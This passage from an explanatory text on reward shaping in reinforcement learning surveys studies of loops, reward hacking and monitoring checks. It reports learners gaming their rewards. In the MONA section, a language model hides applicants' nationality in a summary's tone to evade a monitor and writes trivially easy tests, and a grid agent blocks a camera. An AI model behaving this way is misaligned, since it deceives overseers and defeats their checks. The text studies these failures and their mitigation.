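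A main learner trained only on the task reward can therefore still learn behavior that comes from the shaped reward. Tabular Q-learning would in principle unlearn it, because it can learn from any source of experience as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. Q-learning with neural networks has no such guarantee in general. If the auxiliary learner loops between cells 2 and 3 of the corridor, the main learner also gets almost no useful data until ε falls and it can explore for itself.

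### Guided data in inventory control

*Delayed Heuristic-Behavior-Target Coupling for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning in Inventory Control* (Li, Cheng and Han, 2026) also separates the data-collection policy from the policy to be deployed. In its task, a firm can order goods that arrive after four periods, or pay more to get them immediately. Running out of stock is very expensive. A second version of the task adds persistent disruptions in supply and demand.

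The heuristic comes from planning with a simulation model. For a sampled state, the program tries different first orders, each followed by 1,000 simulated periods under the current target policy, the one intended for deployment. The orders with the best results form a temporary guide. This guide pulls the data-collecting policy towards its choices without changing the reward, while the target policy learns from the task reward.

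Besides learning from the collected data, the target policy has an additional term in its update. Where the two policies disagree, this term makes an order more likely if its estimated advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the effect grows with the disagreement. The target policy can therefore learn good orders from the data-collecting policy and avoid bad ones. Li and colleagues' proofs cover only single updates with the estimates held fixed, so they do not guarantee that the whole process finds the best policy.

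They compared the method, HBPO, with nine others on both versions of the task, with five runs each. For each of the nine, they compared continuing with the same method after 500,000 real interactions with switching to HBPO, starting from the policy learned so far, for the remaining 1.5 million. Switching lowered the average cost in 17 of 18 cases.

Much of the benefit came from improving runs that would otherwise have failed. On the simpler task, four of the five PPO runs ended with costs between 21 and 57 per period, while the fifth ended at 13,800. With the handover, the fifth run ended at 159, and the other four changed little. Across all methods, 36 runs ended with costs above 1,010 without the handover. Handing over to HBPO lowered the cost in 35 of them and brought 29 below 1,010. When HBPO started from scratch, none of its runs ended above that level. Its median cost was then the lowest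 of ten methods on the task with disruptions, but only the seventh lowest on the simpler task.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method. Without the planning guide, three runs on the simpler task ended in very high costs, compared with none for the full method. Random guidance of the same strength led to one such failure and had higher costs than real guidance in 32 of 40 matched runs. Giving the target policy the guided data without the additional term was not enough, since results were worse from a fresh start and some runs that began with another method's policy failed.

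HBPO also relies heavily on its simulation model. Every method in the comparison had the same number of real interactions, and Li and colleagues count simulated interactions separately. Of the nine other methods, only guided policy search used the model. Its runs on both tasks ended with lower costs after switching to HBPO, so access to a model does not explain all of HBPO's gain. A firm without a reliable model of its deliveries and demand could not build the guide this way.

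## When the added reward changes what is learned

Lowering the weight of an added reward only helps if that reward caused the bad policy. A learner can end training with a bad policy for three reasons. The added reward may have changed the optimum, so that the best policy under the shaped reward does poorly on the task. The optimum may be correct, but training produced a different policy. Or the task reward may be wrong, so that the designer would dislike even the best policy for it.

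All three can happen in the corridor. With a bonus of 0.3 for each step right, a learner in cell 3 gets the most reward by looping. With a potential of −0.3 per remaining step, the best policy still walks to the exit, but a greedy learner can get stuck pushing against the wall in cell 0. The task reward is wrong if, for example, the designer wants a learner that starts in cell 2 to fetch a parcel from cell 0 before leaving, but rewards it only for leaving. This example uses the same potential as the wall example. The table compares what the learner does with what the designer wanted.

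| Cause | What the learner does | Shaped return, learned / intended | Task return, learned / intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved optimum | Loops between cells 3 and 2 | 1.42 / 1.30 | 0 / 1 |
| Training failure | Pushes against the wall | 1.20 / 1.93 | 0 / 0.73 |
| Wrong task reward | Leaves without the parcel | 1.50 / 1.19 | 0.90 / 0.59 |

A designer who can script or record the intended behaviour can help explain why the learned policy differs from it by scoring both under the shaped reward and the task reward. If the learned policy scores higher on the shaped reward but lower on the task reward, the added reward has reversed their ranking, which potential-based shaping never does. If it scores lower on both, training has not found the best policy, though the best policy may be a third one that is also bad. If it scores higher on the task reward and the designer still doesn't want it, the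 task reward is at fault. No invariance theorem helps then, because shaping that preserves the best policy only teaches the learner sooner to leave without the parcel.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a learner to keep a simulated bicycle upright while riding it to a goal 1,000 metres away. The learner rode in circles because it wasn't penalized for riding away from the goal.

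Ng and colleagues blamed the form of the added reward for the circling, which suggests that the reward changed the optimal policy. Whether it did depends on the discounting. Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away, the bicycle earns 1 for every metre it gets closer and loses nothing for moving away, and the episode ends at the goal. Each lap of a circle with a radius of 30 metres brings the bicycle 60 metres closer and takes it 60 metres away again, so a lap earns 60. Without discounting, 17 laps earn more than the whole ride to the goal. But a lap is 188 metres long, so riding straight earns reward about three times as fast. Circling forever is the better policy only if a reward 1,000 metres ahead keeps more than about 68% of its value. With stronger discounting, riding straight would be better even under this flawed reward, and a circling learner would have failed to find the optimal policy.

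About twenty years later, Le and Chung used newer algorithms and no shaping to train a single learner that balanced the bicycle and steered it to the target.

### Rewards written by language models

A designer can now ask a language model to write the added reward as a program. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied how such programs go wrong. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5 in most of the experiments, received a description of the task and returned a Python function that computed the shaped reward from each move and from facts such as the learner's position and what it was carrying. A PPO learner then trained on this reward.

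The main tests used nine grid tasks in which the learner sees only a 7 × 7 window of cells. In DoorKey, for example, it has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The table gives the success rate over the last 100 of 3,000 training episodes, averaged over ten runs. It omits three tasks, on which every method stayed below 8%.

| Task | No shaping | Model's first attempt | After revision | Written by hand |
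|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 5 × 5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

Shaping made the larger DoorKey task solvable, but on LavaGap and FourRooms no version of it beat the unshaped learner.

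Wang and colleagues read the generated functions and found two recurring mistakes. The first, which they call reward flooding, lets the learner collect a bonus on every step. One function for the larger DoorKey task gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the learner walked in circles and solved the task in only about 5% of episodes. At their discount factor of 0.99, 0.02 per step adds up to as much as 2 over a long run, so walking can yield more than finishing if reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The second mistake was misreading the environment. In these tasks, action 0 is a left turn and action 2 is a step forward, and a function that mixes up the numbers rewards the wrong moves. A rarer mistake was making bonuses too small to matter.

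On the larger DoorKey task, the standard deviation in success rate was 0.3 percentage points among ten learners trained on the same function, and 47.5 points when each learner had a different function from the same model. Chance in training therefore explains few of the failures there. These figures don't show whether a function that fails every time does so because it changes which policy is optimal or because it misleads every learner in the same way.

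To repair bad functions, Wang and colleagues trained a learner for 500 episodes, then sent the model the learner's results and asked for a revision, up to three times. If the average shaped reward was above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of episodes succeeded, they warned the model of reward hacking, which means collecting reward without doing the task. If the reward and the success rate were both below 0.1, they warned that the shaping was too weak.

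In one DoorKey run, the first reward function gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. The reward for holding the key forever could add up to 1, four times the bonus for opening the door. The learner succeeded in 29% of its trial episodes. The final revision removed the reward for holding the key, raised the door bonus to 0.3, and penalized long periods without progress. The success rate then rose to 99%.

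Much of the gain came from telling the model which mistakes to avoid. With only the numerical results, revision reached 68.6% on the larger DoorKey task and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes raised these to 87.6% and 70.7%. The specific warnings raised them to 97.6% and 86.7%, but with ten runs, these last gains could be due to chance.

In a stricter comparison, Wang and colleagues also gave the model the list and a complete description of the environment for its first attempt. They tested three models on two tasks, and none of the six differences between the first attempt and the revision remained significant after correction for multiple tests. After revision, average success on KeyCorridor rose from 84.2% to 99.9% with Claude Opus 5 and fell from 52.1% to 46.5% with Haiku. A better initial prompt may make most of the repairs unnecessary.

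### Reshaping a learned reward

In language-model training, "reward shaping" often instead means transforming the task reward before the learner trains on it, for example by capping it. In training from human feedback, the task reward is replaced by a score from a reward model, which learns to score responses from people's choices between pairs of them. The problem here is in the task reward itself, because the score only estimates what people prefer. A learner that keeps increasing the score eventually finds responses that the reward model overrates, such as repetitive or very long ones.

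Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained a small model, Gemma2-2B, with PPO. They tracked its average score from the reward model and its win rate, which is how often a larger language model, DeepSeek-V3, preferred its responses to those of the model before reinforcement learning. With ordinary PPO, the score kept rising while the win rate fell. Raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the score and raised the win rate, as did capping the score.

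They concluded that the reward should have a bound, and that it should grow quickly at first and then level off. Their own method, Preference As Reward (PAR), uses

1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))),

where r is the score of the new response and r_ref the score of a reference response to the same prompt. This is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new response.

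Without a KL penalty, such a transformation would not change which response is best, because a higher score always gives a higher reward. With the penalty, it changes how far the learner should move from the reference model. Suppose three responses score 0, 2 and 6 above the reference score, the reference model is equally likely to write each, and β = 0.1. On the raw scores, the best policy under the KL penalty makes the third response e⁴⁰ times as likely as the second, so it writes almost nothing else. PAR turns the scores into 0.50, 0.88 and 0.998. The second response is then about 45 times as likely as the first, but the third is only about 3 times as likely as the second. The learner still gains a lot of reward by moving from a mediocre response to a decent one, but little more by moving to one with a suspiciously high score.

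Fu and colleagues compared PAR with seven other methods. Three changed the reward model, by averaging the weights of several models, by scoring length separately, or by penalizing large scores while the reward model trained. The other four transformed its output. Five of the seven, including clipping, still ended with rising scores and falling win rates. Clipping may have failed because it kept rewards within one standard deviation of their running average, which rises with the learner's scores. A method that takes the logarithm of the sigmoid also failed, although it too levels off at high scores, so an upper limit on the reward is not enough by itself.

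PAR had the highest win rate at the end of training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark, it led by at least five percentage points. The evidence comes from one small model, and another language model judged the responses. Fu and colleagues expect reward hacking to appear even with PAR if training goes on long enough, but PAR gives developers more time to stop training before that happens.

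### Moving the optimum on purpose

Sometimes the designer wants the added reward to change the best policy. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, added a reward to make a simulated robot arm keep its distance from obstacles. The arm had to move its tip to a target past two pillars that it could not observe, though they stood in nearly the same place in every episode. The original reward included a penalty of 0.05 per step and another of 0.2 for each step inside a pillar, which the tip could pass through. Outside the pillars, this reward did not depend on the distance to them, so the best safe path ran right next to their surfaces. A policy that learns this path fails if the pillars are any thicker.

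Hao added a penalty that starts 80 millimetres from a pillar. At a clearance of c millimetres, it is

1.5 × ((80 − c) / 80)²

per step, which is 1.15 at 10 millimetres and 0.24 at 48. Roboticists call this an artificial potential field, but the learner pays the potential itself and not its change. As a potential difference, the penalty for approaching a pillar would come back as a reward on the way out, and the best path would still brush past it.

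Average clearance was 47.9 millimetres in 30 runs with the penalty and 9.6 millimetres in 30 runs without it. When Hao increased the pillars' radius from 30 to 55 millimetres after training, the arm reached its target without touching a pillar in 89.4% of episodes with the penalty and 9.5% without it. But the penalty made the path about 19% longer, and at the end of training the arm reached 93.5% of the targets with the penalty and 99.0% without it.

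The margin depends on the weight of the penalty. In the table, a success is an episode in which the arm reaches the target without touching a pillar. The first row averages 30 runs, and each other row averages 10.

| Weight | Clearance (mm) | Path length (m) | Success, 30 mm pillars | Success, 55 mm pillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 | 0.48 | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.75 | 25.0 | 0.52 | 91.0% | 51.8% |
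| 1.5 | 46.5 | 0.58 | 95.2% | 89.8% |
| 3 | 67.8 | 0.76 | 55.6% | 54.4% |

With a weight of 3, three of the ten learners never learned to reach the target.

The best policy under the original reward was not what Hao wanted, so an added reward that preserved it would not have helped. Raising the collision penalty, the obvious alternative, worked much less reliably. With a penalty of 10 instead of 0.2, average clearance was 17.3 millimetres, and only two of ten learners succeeded in at least half of the episodes with the thickest pillars. Hao tried only one other penalty in a full test, so a still larger one might work. The arm also learned to keep a fixed distance from two pillars in known places, which would not help it with obstacles elsewhere.

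### Approval without a long horizon

A looping learner gives up a reward now for more reward later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this incentive by training the learner to maximize only the next reward. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, gives the learner

r + r_A

at each step, where r is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. They describe this approval as a kind of reward shaping.

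Suppose an overseer gives a reward of 0.3 for every step right in the corridor. The same bonus makes an ordinary learner loop, but a learner that considers only the next reward steps right in every cell and reaches the exit. But if the overseer mistakenly approves moving left in cell 2, this second learner will never correct the mistake.

The calculation resembles Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with λ = 0, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Cheng and colleagues raised λ to recover the best policy for the task, but Farquhar and colleagues keep the horizon short because they don't trust the reward over many steps. A learner with a long horizon may discover a plan that earns a lot of reward but is bad in a way no human overseer would recognize.

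They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks:

- Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The ordinary learner wrote correct but very simple tests, which made them easy to pass.
- The same model summarized a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone. In the training data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, so the ordinary learner hid it in the tone of the summary. Given identical finances, it described a Welsh applicant favourably and an English one with doubts.
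- In a grid world, the learner earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. The ordinary learner blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both in. Without discounting, the second reward is worth up to 100 extra steps.

The MONA learners did none of this. They collected less of the measured reward, but their programs did better on separate, more thorough tests, and their loan decisions were about as accurate as they could be without using nationality.

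The approval must not depend on what happens next. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the decision from the learner's summary and used the result as the approval. The learner again hid the nationality in the tone, and the frozen model picked it up. Value estimates from a guiding policy's rollouts are produced in much the same way, so using them as the approval could bring back the problem that MONA removes.

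MONA does not prevent cheating in a single step. In the programming task, the learner could still write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. A learner trained with MONA also misses good plans that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. They thought this loss was too great to justify using MONA on the systems of early 2025, and recommended better monitoring instead.

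### Checks and what they miss

The basic check is to score the learner on the task reward alone throughout training, but automating this check can produce false alarms. On a running task with no definition of success, the success rate that Wang and colleagues computed was always zero, so a reward-hacking warning appeared in every round and the language model removed useful parts of the reward. On a hopping robot, this learner averaged a return of 525, while an unshaped learner with the same number of episodes averaged 882. On KeyCorridor, where early success is rare even with a good reward, average success over three runs rose from 71% to 100% when they turned the warning off.

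A policy can also score well on the task and still have a problem. Because the arm could pass through the pillars, almost every policy in Hao's experiments reached the target, including some that hit a pillar in 80% of episodes. Even when Hao counted only safe arrivals, the learners with and without the added penalty did about equally well at the original pillar size. The difference appeared only with thicker pillars. If the task reward is wrong, the designer needs a test that does not depend on it. Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each loan application. The ordinary learner's accuracy dropped sharply, which showed that it was using nationality.

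Another check is to remove F and continue training. If the task score improves, F was holding the policy back. If the score doesn't change, the check is inconclusive, because the old bonuses remain in the value estimates for a while and a learner that has stopped exploring may never find anything better. After long training on the corridor loop, for example, a learner may not reach the exit often enough to learn its value. Training a new learner without F avoids leftover bonuses, but on the larger DoorKey task such a learner succeeds only 2.3% of the time, so we can learn little about F from it.

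When F has several parts, the designer has to remove them one at a time to see which one changed the behavior. Hao's unshaped learner lacked both the penalty for being near the pillars and a penalty for passing over them. A further test removed only the penalty for being near the pillars and produced nearly the same small clearance, so the penalty for passing over them was not responsible for the margin.

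Varying F's weight is often more informative than removing F. If F is an exact potential difference, the best policy should stay the same at every weight, although learning speed may change a lot. In Hao's table, clearance grows steadily with the weight, as expected if the penalty moves the optimum. If a policy copies more of a guide's mistakes as the penalty for disagreeing with the guide grows, that is also a sign that the optimum has moved.

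Behaviour can also change abruptly between two weights, as it does in the corridor once the bonus is large enough that looping gives a higher return. A weight that passes the test is safe only for the discount factor used in that test.

In a small environment, the designer can look for profitable loops before training. If one lap of k moves earns a discounted reward of L, repeating it forever is worth L / (1 − γ^k). The designer has to compare this with the value of finishing rather than with zero, because a harmless lap can also earn a positive reward. The designer can also use a program to solve the shaped task exactly and see what the best policy does.

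In larger environments, the designer can train a learner on F alone and watch what it does, or write candidate routes by hand. To test whether the arm could earn more by going over the pillars, Hao tried 75 such routes for each of 12 targets. Under the reward without the added penalties, the best of them earned 2.24 on average, compared with 3.27 for the learned route between the pillars. The routes differed only in height and in where they rose and came down, so a better one may exist outside that set.
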